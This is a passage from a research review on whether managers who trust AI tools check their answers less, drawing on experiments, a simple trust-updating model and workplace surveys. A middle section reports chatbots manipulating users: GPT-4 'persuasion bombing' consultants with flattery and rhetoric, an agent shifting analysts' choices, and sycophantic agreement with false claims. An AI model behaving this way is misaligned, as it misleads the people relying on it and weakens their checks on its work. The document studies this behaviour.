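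Experiments on accountability have had less consistent results. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, played human resources staff. An AI dashboard rated ten job applicants, and participants had to choose the best five. The dashboard rated two applicants too high and one too low. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages, and the software recorded every page they opened.

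One group received only basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. A third read that European data protection law obliged them to check, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards. In the first of two hiring tasks, the basic group opened 8.3 detailed pages on average, the group warned about errors opened 15.2, and the responsibility group opened 10.5. Only the group warned about errors differed significantly from the basic group.

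The result favours the distrust view, because a warning about errors increased checking and a legal duty did not clearly do so. People in the responsibility group did report feeling more responsible, so they had taken in the message. But each group had only about 30 people, and their behaviour varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Kupfer and colleagues add that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, which may have made the other groups feel accountable too. The participants were also students choosing imaginary applicants, so they would not have to work with the person they picked.

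In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report a similar result for airline pilots in a flight simulation. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable did better. A sense of duty that people already have may therefore matter more than one an experimenter gives them. Alternatively, careful pilots may both feel more accountable and make fewer mistakes, without the feeling making them careful.

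Accountability did help in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students the researchers made accountable. These students may have checked the worse aid more carefully, or they may have ignored it more.

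A company rule can cause checking more directly than a general sense of responsibility does. If a firm disciplines managers who approve AI recommendations without opening the underlying records, skipping the check is risky even when the recommendation is right. Managers will then open the records whether they think the tool never fails or think it is hopeless, so asking them whether they check would reveal almost nothing about their trust.

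Trust could still affect how well managers follow the rule, as it did for the respondent in Kelley and colleagues' survey whose employer required checks. To obey the same rule, a trusting manager might open the delivery records for ten seconds, while a doubtful one might compare every date.

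## The view that checking builds trust

On this view, people learn how far to trust an AI tool from the evidence their checks provide, so those who check more should end up trusting a good tool more. A manager who has checked 20 supplier recommendations against the delivery records and found 18 of them sound has good reason to trust the tool. A colleague who has never opened the records can judge it only by its reputation and by how convincing its answers look.

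Checks may matter especially to managers because they learn so little from the results of their decisions. If a purchasing manager drops a supplier, she will never know whether its deliveries would have improved. If she keeps it and it fails a year later, the cause may be something no tool could have predicted. By contrast, an operator who hands a pump over to automation can soon see whether the automation works.

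### How checks change trust

Suppose that the manager starts with no idea how good the tool is. She thinks as if she had already seen four answers, two right and two wrong, so she expects it to be right 50% of the time. Each check adds a real answer to the four imagined ones:

expected accuracy = (2 + right answers found) ÷ (4 + answers checked).

If a manager checks 20 answers and 18 are right, she expects the tool to be right 83% of the time (20 ÷ 24). If only 8 are right, she expects 42% (10 ÷ 24). A colleague who never checks still expects 50% from either tool.

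| Answers checked | Tool that is right 90% of the time | Tool that is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 79% | 43% |
| 20 | 83% | 42% |
| 100 | 88% | 40% |

Early checks change the manager's trust the most. A first right answer raises it from 50% to 60%, but after 18 right answers out of 20, another raises it only from 83% to 84%.

The three views therefore make different predictions about people who check more:

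| View | With a good tool | With a poor tool |
|---|---|---|
| People check because they distrust | They trust it less | They trust it less |
| Checking is a routine | No difference | No difference |
| Checking builds trust | They trust it more | They trust it less |

A survey could miss this pattern if it mixed users of good and poor tools. If half the managers used each tool, those who had made 20 checks would expect 62.5% accuracy on average, only 12.5 points more than those who had made none. Among users of the good tool, the gap would be 33 points. A correlation near zero, like the one Pyae found among chatbot users, could therefore come from combining a positive relationship among users of good tools with a negative one among users of poor tools.

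The prediction also depends on people initially underestimating a good tool. Suppose a manager expects a tool to be right 90% of the time, as if she had seen 18 right answers and two wrong ones, but it is right 80% of the time. After checking 20 answers and finding 16 right, she expects 85%. A colleague who also started at 90% but never checked still expects 90%, so the manager who checked trusts the tool less, even though it is fairly good. Checking moves trust towards the tool's real accuracy, so it raises trust only in people who had underestimated the tool.

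Poor checks can raise trust when it ought to fall. Suppose the manager only skims the answers and notices half the errors. When the poor tool gets 12 of 20 answers wrong, she finds six of the errors and counts the six she missed as right answers. She therefore counts 14 successes and expects 67% accuracy from a tool that is right 40% of the time.

People do respond to evidence when they get it. The students whose assistant was always wrong, for example, rated it as unreliable. But Jones and colleagues gave those students the correct answers, as researchers do in most feedback experiments. Such experiments don't show whether people learn in the same way from checks they choose to make at work.

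### Employees using an AI search tool

*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees as it introduced AI search for human resources questions, such as those about leave and pay. The AI answers linked to their sources, and employees could still use the old search system. The researchers analysed search logs, surveyed 25 employees, only three of whom were managers, and interviewed ten.

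Ali and colleagues conclude that employees built trust by checking sources, comparing systems, and asking colleagues or the HR department when in doubt. Repeated use could change people's first impressions, but only if the system behaved consistently. One interviewee, responsible for the AI product, said, "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer" and described consulting managers, colleagues and friends before a big decision.

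Thirteen of the 25 survey respondents said they never or rarely clicked the sources in AI answers. The researchers warn against using clicks to sort respondents into trusting and distrustful, since some didn't click because the answer was enough for their needs. Average trust in the new tool was 3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for the old system. Since so many respondents rarely opened a source, some of this trust probably came from something other than checking. Ali and colleagues suggest that some employees trusted the tool simply because it was an approved company system. One interviewee thought that people were "trusting AI too much".

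The survey can't show whether the employees who clicked sources trusted the AI answers more. Its trust question covered all of a system's search results, including those without an AI answer, and 25 people are too few for a useful correlation. Six of the ten interviewees had worked on the project team, so they had probably thought more about checking than ordinary users had.

The interviews also suggest why some people never learn that a tool is good. Employees gave up quickly when AI answers were wrong or irrelevant. Even if a tool is right 90% of the time, the first answer checked will be wrong for one new user in ten, and her estimate of the tool's accuracy will fall from 50% to 40%. If she gives up then, she won't make the further checks that would correct her estimate.

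### Managers at an engineering consultancy

For their master's thesis, *Managerial Use of Generative AI*, Wikner and Bårdén (2025) interviewed nine managers at the engineering consultancy Rejlers. The managers said they checked ChatGPT's output before using it for anything important. One compared this to hiring, where an employer contacts a candidate's references even after a very good interview. Wikner and Bårdén conclude that managers come to trust generative AI by repeatedly testing its answers against what they know.

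Managers who knew a subject well could tell whether an answer was right, so they were willing to use ChatGPT for more complex and consequential tasks. But their knowledge also made them more critical of its answers. The thesis calls this the "domain knowledge trust paradox". Managers who knew less kept to simple tasks where a mistake would do little harm, and one manager usually turned to Google for unfamiliar subjects. Expertise mattered less for brainstorming, because the ideas did not have to be accurate.

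An engineer who finds every error in a mediocre tool's answers will rate the tool lower than a colleague who misses half of them. She can still use it for harder work, because she will catch its errors before they do harm. She trusts the answers she has checked but may not trust one she hasn't checked.

This distinction weakens the case that checking builds trust. When the delivery records support a recommendation, the purchasing manager has good reason to believe it even if she thinks the tool is poor. Her trust in the tool grows only if she becomes more confident about answers she has not checked. Much of the confidence the Rejlers managers described was in answers they had checked. Wikner and Bårdén also found that managers sought a second opinion before important decisions as part of their normal work, which fits the routine view equally well.

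Interviews with nine people at one firm can show how some managers think about trust, but not how common their habits are. Three of them had little or no experience using generative AI at work. The researchers interviewed each manager only once, so they did not observe anyone's trust growing.

### How people react to errors

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked what happens when people learn that chatbots hallucinate, or make false statements that look plausible. They surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, using mostly open-ended questions. They did not analyse managers separately.

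Of the 187 respondents who used chatbots, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small fall and 31% a large one. The learning mechanism can explain why trust fell for some people and not for others. One wrong answer lowers a newcomer's trust from 50% to 40%, but lowers the trust of someone who has found 18 of 20 answers right only from 83% to 80%. People who already expected mistakes would have even less reason to change their minds. Others had more to learn, including one respondent who began to doubt every answer AI had ever given them after seeing the survey's example of a hallucination.

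But trust would also stay the same if people ignored the evidence. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because it ran only once and didn't measure how accurate the AI's answers had been. Its questions about trust also focused on errors, so it can't show whether successful checks raise trust.

In the same survey, 38% of respondents said they always check, 51% selectively and 11% never. Ryser and colleagues did not compare trust between these groups. Some respondents varied their trust according to the stakes. One trusted the chatbot "100%" when a mistake was acceptable but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes don't make a chatbot less accurate, so this person's stated trust partly reflected how much risk they were willing to take.

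### When people stop checking

Successful checks can eventually make further checks seem unnecessary. Suppose that acting on a wrong recommendation would cost £2,000 and that a £200 check would always expose the error. The purchasing manager should check as long as she thinks the chance of an error is above 10%. If her estimate starts at 50% and every answer she checks is right, it falls to 10% after 16 checks. After the 17th it is 9.5%, so she stops checking.

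In a survey at that point, the manager would report high trust and no checking. A colleague who started using the tool last week would report moderate trust and checking everything. More checking would therefore go with less trust, as the distrust view predicts, even though the first manager came to trust the tool by checking it. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents described this sequence. It could also explain part of the negative relationship Lee and colleagues found between task confidence in AI and critical thinking. To find the positive relationship, researchers would have to compare people's current trust with their earlier checking.

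Once the manager stops checking, she may not notice if the tool gets worse. Suppose an update lowers its accuracy from 95% to 80%. She would find the first error after about five answers on average if she checked every answer, and after about 50 if she checked one in ten. If she checked none, she would discover the problem only when a mistake did visible harm.

### Asking the same chatbot

A manager can also check an answer by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. This takes a few seconds, but it provides evidence only if the chatbot is more likely to stand by right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a manager thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the chatbot stands by 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. If it stands by this answer, the chance that the answer is right rises only to 71%. Suppose instead that she checks the delivery records, which support 95%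 of right recommendations but only 10% of wrong ones. If they support this one, the chance rises to 96%. A manager who gives the chatbot's reassurance the same weight as the records will therefore be 25 percentage points too confident.

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues examined how a chatbot responded when consultants challenged it. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group used OpenAI's GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, and the 72 may be the ones who tried to check the answers.

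Consultants often asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions. Its first replies added more statistics to support the original recommendation. If the consultants kept questioning it, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges brought a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. One reply contained an apology for the confusion, followed by a remark that the consultant had not provided any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

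A consultant who repeatedly challenged GPT-4 would therefore receive the most arguments for its answer and might mistake each one for new evidence. But Walsh reports no ratings of the consultants' trust and no count of how many changed their minds. Randazzo thinks the replies persuade some people, while others feel "beaten down enough" to accept the output. The second group would rely on the answer without trusting it more.

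Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, notes that the researchers used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and doubts that their task had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 was not clearly wrong to keep its recommendation, since a good analyst might also defend a reasonable choice. But if a chatbot defends every answer, its defense still doesn't help the user tell good answers from bad ones.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster, because coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. GPT-4's replies to the consultants also began with extra information. But the four experiments tested persuasion in general, and their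 participants were not checking answers for work.

*ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, a news report by the Ukrainian outlet OBOZ.UA, describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts evaluated an advisory programme for farms with help from an AI agent. The analysts made four choices of method, each between two defensible options, and a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. When the agent argued against an analyst's initial preference, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 52% of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's. The researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use. Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible.

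People may also challenge an AI less than they would a colleague. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to the participants' belief that arguing with an AI would not change its position.

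Some models correct their mistakes when users ask them to reconsider. Inc. Russia reports a University of Arizona study in which researchers showed seven models their own earlier endorsements of false claims. Four models, including GPT-4o, corrected all of these errors, but ChatGPT 3.5 corrected only 32%. In the same study, when researchers argued for false claims, DeepSeek-R1 endorsed them in 22.2% of its responses, though some of these may have been sarcastic. So when a chatbot changes its answer under pressure, the first answer may still have been right. Newer models may behave differently.

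A chatbot can also agree with a user by repeating what the user told it. Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يوافقك.. وقد يزيد ثقتك بقرار خاطئ* describes research on this problem that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced in November 2026. Suppose the purchasing manager tells a chatbot that a supplier is late and expensive, and it agrees that she should drop the supplier. If she treats this as independent confirmation, she counts her own reasons twice and becomes more confident without any new evidence. Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat. The manager could check the delivery records, which do not depend on what she told the chatbot and so can show that both are wrong.

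## What surveys of managers and staff report

Firms rarely record which AI answers their managers check, so most evidence about managers' habits comes from questionnaires. In the main workplace surveys of 2025 and 2026, the share of people who say they check AI answers ranges from 24% to 99%. These surveys almost never report whether the people who check are the ones who trust AI.

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund it, but a University of Melbourne team ran it independently. Respondents with jobs answered extra questions about AI at work, and for some of these the researchers compared managers with people in other occupations.

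Charter, a US company that researches and writes about work, surveyed 5,002 office workers who use AI and work at companies with at least 100 staff. *Axios* (2026), an account of the results by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, lists 503 executives, 1,547 middle managers and 2,952 other staff.

Three surveys come from the UK. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* describes a survey of business leaders by GWI, a consumer research company. The polling firm Censuswide ran the other two. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower, not faster* describes its survey of 1,000 decision-makers for the AI developer UnlikelyAI, and TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* describes its survey of 2,000 workers for the training company O'Reilly.

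Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports a survey of employed US adults by Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing CVs. WalkMe, which sells software that guides staff through other software, compares senior leaders with workers at large companies in *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026). CNews's *Топ-менеджеры не готовы доверять ИИ управленческие решения* reports how senior managers and company owners answered a survey by Russia's Association of Managers.

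| Sponsor and date | Sample | Trust question | Checking question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, November 2024 to January 2025 | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries, including employees | Willingness to rely on AI, or share data with it, at work | How often they rely on output without evaluating it; how often they verify it | 53% of employees trust it; 66% of those who use AI have relied on output without evaluating it; 56% verify most of the time or always |
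| Charter, August 2026 | 5,002 US office workers who use AI | Whether they trust AI more than their own judgement | None reported | 32.8% of executives, 34.8% of middle managers, 16.3% of other staff |
| GWI | UK business leaders | None reported | Whether and how they verify outputs | 29% most of the time; 31% only occasionally; 36% with another AI tool |
| UnlikelyAI, March 2026 | 1,000 UK decision-makers | Whether they trust AI outputs at work | Time spent checking each week | 87% trust them; 99% spend at least some time checking |
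| O'Reilly | 2,000 UK workers | None reported | Whether they verify an answer before proceeding | 24% do |
| Resume Now, December 2025 | 1,012 employed US adults | "Trust as is" was one answer to the checking question | How often they review output | 40% every time; 25% most of the time; 17% only if something seems off; 18% trust it as is |
| WalkMe, early 2026 | 1,700 senior leaders and 2,050 workers in 14 countries | Whether they trust AI for complex or high-impact work | None reported | 61% of leaders, 9% of workers |
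| Association of Managers | Senior managers from over 170 Russian companies | One question covered both trust and checking | The same question | 47% rather trust AI but check it; 39% rely on it only for simple tasks; 12% distrust it; 2% trust it fully |

The highest and lowest checking rates came from the same polling firm in the same country, so differences in question wording probably explain much of the spread.

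GWI also found that 56% of leaders had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later turned out to be wrong or misleading. In O'Reilly's survey, 39% of workers had acted on AI answers that were inaccurate or unsuitable. Neither figure shows whether the people who made these mistakes had checked the AI's answers.

### Who paid for the surveys

Most of the survey sponsors sell something that would fix the problem they found. O'Reilly sells training, and its spokesperson called the low rate of checking "a training and trust problem, not an AI problem". WalkMe sells guidance inside software, and argues that traditional training can't keep up. UnlikelyAI's chief executive blamed the weaknesses of large language models and recommended systems that can explain their decisions, such as UnlikelyAI's own. GWI sells survey data, and its chief executive said leaders need fresh evidence from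 real people.

The sponsors disagree about whether checking is good. O'Reilly, GWI and Resume Now treat too little checking as a danger. UnlikelyAI estimates that checking costs large UK businesses £29 billion a year, and WalkMe counts the pause to verify an answer as lost productivity. Connext Global (2026), an outsourcing company, found that 70% of respondents thought reliable AI needs light review or dedicated oversight by people.

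KPMG has an interest too, as its global head of AI connects the findings to the firm's "Trusted AI" work for clients in the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. But the university team controlled the design and analysis, and its report gives far more detail about its questions than the company surveys. The products that Charter and the Association of Managers might promote are less obvious.

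A sponsor's interest is more likely to affect which questions the sponsor asks and which answers it puts in the headline than to make its percentages false. An alarming percentage is easier to publicize than a correlation, which may be one reason so few surveys report correlations.

### Why two percentages cannot show a relationship

Suppose a firm surveys 100 managers and finds that 60 trust AI answers and 60 check them. The number who do both could be anywhere from 20 to 60. Only 40 managers don't trust the answers, so at least 20 of the 60 who check must also trust them. At most, all 60 who trust the answers also check them.

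| Managers who trust and check | Checking among the 60 who trust AI | Checking among the 40 who don't | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 100% | −0.67 |
| 36 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 60 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

In the first row, every manager who doesn't trust AI checks its answers, but only a third of those who trust it do, which fits the distrust view. In the second row, trust makes no difference to checking, as would happen if checking were routine. In the third row, only the managers who trust AI check its answers, which could happen if they had come to trust a good tool by checking it. The firm would report the same two percentages in all three cases.

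In general, the share who do both is at most the smaller of the two percentages and at least their sum minus 100, or zero if that is negative. This range is narrow only when one of the percentages is close to 0 or 100.

In UnlikelyAI's survey, 87% of decision-makers said they trust AI outputs and 99% said they check at least some of them, so at least 86% said both. The survey provides almost no evidence about whether trust affects checking, because nearly everyone checks. Even if the 1% who never check all distrusted AI, about 92% of those who distrust it would still check. To find a difference, UnlikelyAI would have to compare people who trust AI with people who distrust it on how much, or how carefully, they check.

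Two of Gillespie and colleagues' figures are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Among employees who use AI, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, yet 56% said they verify its accuracy most of the time or always. At least 22% must have given both answers. Both can be true of the same person, because the 66% includes 24% who had relied on unevaluated output only "rarely". For example, a manager who checks nine answers out of ten belongs in both groups.

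### The missing cross-tabulation

To find out whether managers who trust AI more check its answers less, a firm would need a cross-tabulation, a table showing how often its managers check at each level of trust. No workplace survey appears to have published one. UnlikelyAI asked the same decision-makers about both trust and checking, so it could produce one from its existing data.

The Association of Managers survey came closest to measuring how checking relates to trust, because it asked about both in one question. The 47% who said they rather trust AI but check its conclusions are more evidence that managers can do both. But only that answer mentioned checking, so a manager who distrusts AI and checks every line would have to choose "distrust", and the survey would not count her as someone who checks.

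Resume Now's question has the opposite flaw because it offered trusting the output "as is" as an alternative to reviewing it, so someone who trusts AI and reviews everything would be counted only as a reviewer. Also, only 40% of the respondents said they had used AI tools for work, so either the review figures come from about 400 people, or they include many people who had not used AI for work.

The Russian managers' other answers suggest that they supervise AI more closely when more is at stake. CNews reports that 83% were ready to let it find and analyse information, but only 27% would let it prepare recommendations for strategic decisions, and 9% would let it work without constant supervision. Most also wanted a person to make the final decision on some matters, such as relations with clients and partners (91%). This fits the cost-benefit account of checking. But the managers were describing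 what they would be willing to do, and only 7% chose the ability to evaluate AI recommendations critically as a leader's most important skill, while more than half chose the ability to give AI tasks and use it effectively.

Gillespie and colleagues built a statistical model relating trust to "critical engagement" with AI, which is close to checking. Critical engagement covers verifying AI output, evaluating it critically, considering the tool's limitations, and thinking about whether one is using it appropriately and ethically. The data came from employees in general at organisations that use AI.

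| Predictor | Coefficient for critical engagement |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI and skill in using it | 0.41 |
| Trust in AI at work | −0.24 |
| Benefits experienced from AI | 0.21 |
| Responsible AI governance at the organisation | 0.11 |
| Negative effects experienced from AI | 0.06 |

The coefficient for trust supports the distrust view. Among employees with the same knowledge, experience of AI and employer policies, those who trust AI more tend to engage with it less critically. The researchers conclude that organisations should avoid encouraging blind trust.

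But employees who trust AI also tend to know more about it and to have benefited more from it, and both of those go with more critical engagement. If the coefficients are standardised, a rough calculation shows how far this offsets the negative effect. The simple correlation between trust and critical engagement equals the coefficient for trust, plus each other coefficient multiplied by that predictor's correlation with trust. Trust had a correlation of 0.53 with benefits and of between 0.23 and 0.45 with the various measures of AI knowledge, skill and training. Taking 0.4 for knowledge and skill, and leaving out the two smallest predictors, gives

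−0.24 + (0.41 × 0.4) + (0.21 × 0.53) ≈ 0.04.

So employees who trust AI may be about as critical of it as those who don't, even though trust itself makes people less critical. That would match the near-zero correlation Pyae found among chatbot users. If so, a firm could find no relationship between trust and checking in its own survey and still have managers who trust AI more than their knowledge of it justifies.

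The survey was taken at one time, so the model cannot establish the direction of cause. Employees may have trusted AI because they rarely looked closely enough to find its mistakes. The measure of critical engagement also includes ethical reflection, so the coefficient for verifying alone could be larger or smaller.

### Whether managers differ from staff

Managers trust AI more than other staff do in all three surveys that compare the two groups' trust. Gillespie and colleagues found that 65% of managers trust AI at work, compared with 41% to 53% of people in other occupations. Charter found that middle managers were about twice as likely as other staff to trust AI over their own judgement.

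If Charter's sample was close to random, the gap of 18.5 percentage points between middle managers and other staff is far too large to be chance. The gap between executives and middle managers is only two points, which chance could easily produce with 503 executives. But the question asked people to compare AI with themselves, so a manager could say yes because she thinks highly of AI or because she doubts herself. About two-thirds of managers didn't say yes. Charter also left out anyone who doesn't use AI, including managers who distrust it too much to try it. The survey did not test whether managers follow AI's advice when they make important decisions.

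WalkMe reports by far the largest gap, 52 points, but its comparison is the weakest. It surveyed leaders and workers separately and describes the two trust measures in different words. The leaders were responsible for technology strategy and spending, including on AI, so many were judging something they had helped to buy. The workers included people who don't use AI, and 33% of workers hadn't used it at all, according to WalkMe's *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026).

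In a survey by Workiva, which sells software for traceable financial reporting, 84% of 847 top executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output that no person had reviewed (Lagonsin, 2026, *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*). Yet 26% said internal audits had caught AI mistakes before they reached the board or the public.

*Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a second Resume Now survey, in which 97% of US workers said they rely on human judgement first. This seems to contradict Charter's result, but the question was about where people turn first, and human judgement included advice from colleagues and managers. Someone could consult a colleague first and still believe the AI when the two disagree.

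It is harder to say whether managers check less. GWI's leaders cannot be usefully compared with O'Reilly's workers because the two companies asked different questions. Gillespie and colleagues' measure of complacent use is the best available comparison. It combines relying on unevaluated output with behaviour such as hiding AI use or breaking company rules, and it includes people who do these things only rarely. Among managers, 62% reported such use, compared with 54% or 55% in other occupations. Managers also use AI more often, which gives them more opportunities to misuse it. When the researchers accounted for frequency of use, they listed younger people, higher earners and people with AI training as more likely to be complacent, but did not list managers.

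### Why managers might trust AI more

Managers may trust AI more than other staff do for reasons unrelated to managing. They tend to earn more, and in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, how much people used and trusted AI differed most between income groups and between people with and without AI training. A well-paid specialist with the same training might trust AI as much as a manager does. Managers were also more likely to say AI had made work more efficient (75%, against 55% to 67% in other occupations), so some of their extra trust may come from good experiences with it.

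Charter's explanation is time pressure. In *Üst düzey yöneticiler yapay zekaya neden kendilerinden daha çok güveniyor?*, the Turkish newspaper Sabah reports that Brian Elliott, one of the survey's researchers, thinks senior managers are under pressure to answer many questions at once, and that AI lets them look quick and confident without knowing all the details. A survey by Confluent, which sells real-time data software, supports his point about pressure. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 62% of UK leaders in that survey said they don't have enough time to analyse data before a decision is due.

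Lack of time explains why a manager would act on an answer without checking it better than it explains why she would believe the answer. But Charter asked people to compare AI with their own judgement, and a manager who has had ten minutes to think about a supplier may reasonably doubt her own view. Milburn (2026) reports in *The AI influence* that 70% of the 200 top executives in Confluent's survey question their own judgement when it conflicts with AI recommendations. The students who followed an always-wrong assistant when they were unsure of themselves did something similar.

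Another possible reason is that managers work further from the details. Observer's *The A.I. Risk Nobody Audits* (2026) describes a survey of 154 US market research professionals by the research company Knit. Ninety percent said they spend time fixing AI outputs before senior leaders see them. If this is common, leaders see better AI outputs than their staff do. Suppose a tool's answers are right 70% of the time and staff correct two-thirds of the wrong ones. The answers that reach the purchasing manager will then be right 90% of the time. If her trust matches the accuracy of those answers, it will be much too high when she asks the tool a question herself.

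Knit's respondents were specialists describing the value of their own work, so they may have overstated how much of it reaches senior leaders. Staff do often doubt their leaders' understanding of AI. In another WalkMe survey, of 2,037 US workers, 53.6% had felt that a senior leader didn't fully understand the AI strategy they were promoting (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*).

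Managers may also be right to trust AI more than their staff do, because they work further from the detail. Experts cited by Sabah warn that AI writes excellent summaries for bosses but is less reliable on specific, complex problems. If managers mostly ask for summaries and their staff mostly ask about complex problems, each group's level of trust could be right for its own tasks.

### Answering for other people's work

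Managers have to answer for what their teams produce, which should make them check more, however much they trust AI. The UnlikelyAI survey suggests that decision-makers can feel this pressure even when they trust AI. More than 65% of them felt anxious or nervous when using AI for work that others would see, and 87% trusted its outputs, so at least 52% must have been anxious or nervous despite trusting it.

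Having to explain a decision may also affect which answers managers reject. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers, conducted for the software company SAS, in which about three-quarters said they trust generative AI. Their most common reason for overriding an AI decision was that it came with too little explanation, which they cited more than twice as often as the output being wrong. A manager who can't explain a recommendation to her board may reject it even when it is right, which would be underreliance.

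Leaders disagree about who is accountable if an AI-informed decision goes wrong. In GWI's survey, 34% said responsibility is shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output. A manager who thinks the provider will take the blame has less reason to check the AI's answers.

A manager may also not know that she is looking at an AI answer. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of employees who use AI had hidden this or presented AI-generated content as their own. ITPro's *'Botsitting' is destroying productivity* reports a survey by Glean, which sells AI tools for the workplace, in which 69% of digital workers in the US, UK and Australia admitted to passing on AI work that they hadn't reviewed, didn't fully understand or couldn't defend. Because the figure combines all three, the share who hadn't reviewed the work could be much lower.

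If an analyst gives a purchasing manager an AI-written report on late deliveries, the manager may think the analyst wrote it and check the figures because she always checks the analyst's figures. Her stated trust in AI would not affect that check, and she would probably not count it if a survey asked how often she verifies AI output.

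## What questions about trust, confidence and checking measure

Workplace surveys have worded the question about checking in at least three ways, which helps explain why their checking rates differ so much. Suppose the purchasing manager gets 40 AI answers in a week and checks 30. If she is asked whether she always checks, she has to say no. If she is asked whether she spends some time each week checking, she will say yes, but so will a colleague who checked one answer out of 40. If she is asked whether she checks an answer before proceeding, she could fairly say yes or no.

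O'Reilly surveyed UK workers about checking "before proceeding", as TechRadar reported, but it is unclear what counts as proceeding. If a manager sends an AI-written draft to her team and then checks its figures before the board sees it, she has proceeded before checking if sharing the draft counts, but not if only acting on the figures does.

Words for frequency are also vague. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI answers in their search results said they always or often click the links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. One person may call one click in five "often" and another "rarely".

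GWI's survey of UK business leaders mixed the frequency of checking with the method. The shares that ITPro reports for checking most of the time, checking only occasionally and cross-checking with another AI tool add up to 96%, which suggests that leaders could choose only one answer. If so, a leader who checks most outputs with a second AI tool would have had to choose between two true answers.

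Asking people whether they should check gives a different result from asking whether they do. In the *consumer ai survey april 2026* (2026) by F-Secure, which sells security software, almost all respondents said checking was their own responsibility, yet 70.1% said they check only sometimes, rarely or never.

Even carefully tested questionnaires can mix behaviour with good intentions. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a 13-item scale with five statements about checking. Respondents rate how much they agree that they often check AI content, that they try to check whether it is reliable, and that they think checking its accuracy is important. A busy manager could agree strongly with the last two and check almost nothing. Another statement begins "I sometimes check other sources", and someone who always checks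 them might take "sometimes" literally and disagree.

### Whether people check and how thoroughly

Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, measured separately whether people check AI answers and how many sources they use. They surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, 95% of whom were under 35. About 85% said they check answers against an outside source, most often Google, but the typical respondent used only one source.

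A group can be less likely to check AI answers but consult more sources on average. Oyemike and colleagues counted how many of four kinds of problem each respondent had with AI, such as unreliable answers or slow connections. Among those with one kind, 82% checked, using 1.48 sources on average. Of the six people with all four kinds, four (67%) checked, but the average number of sources was 3.5. Six people are too few to support a conclusion about such users, but the example shows why a survey should report both measures. Trust might affect whether managers check, how many sources they consult, or both.

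Neither measure shows how often someone checks. A person who looks up one AI answer a year on Google and a person who looks up every answer there would both count as checkers with one source.

Oyemike and colleagues' definition of a non-checker also limits what the survey can show about trust. Apart from three people who gave no answer, non-checkers were those who chose only "I find the answers from AI tools satisfactory". Managers who thought the answers were poor but never checked them had no way to say so. Anyone who used this question to test whether people who trust AI check its answers less would find that they do, partly because non-checkers had to express satisfaction. Oyemike and colleagues did not use the question that way, and they state that they did not treat checking as a measure of trust.

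Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked about specific steps instead. They surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least once a month. Respondents said how often, from never to always, they take each of seven steps:

- looking up more information online
- reviewing the sources the AI provides
- comparing answers from several chatbots
- reading what others have said about the topic online
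- discussing it with a friend, colleague or relative
- discussing it with an expert
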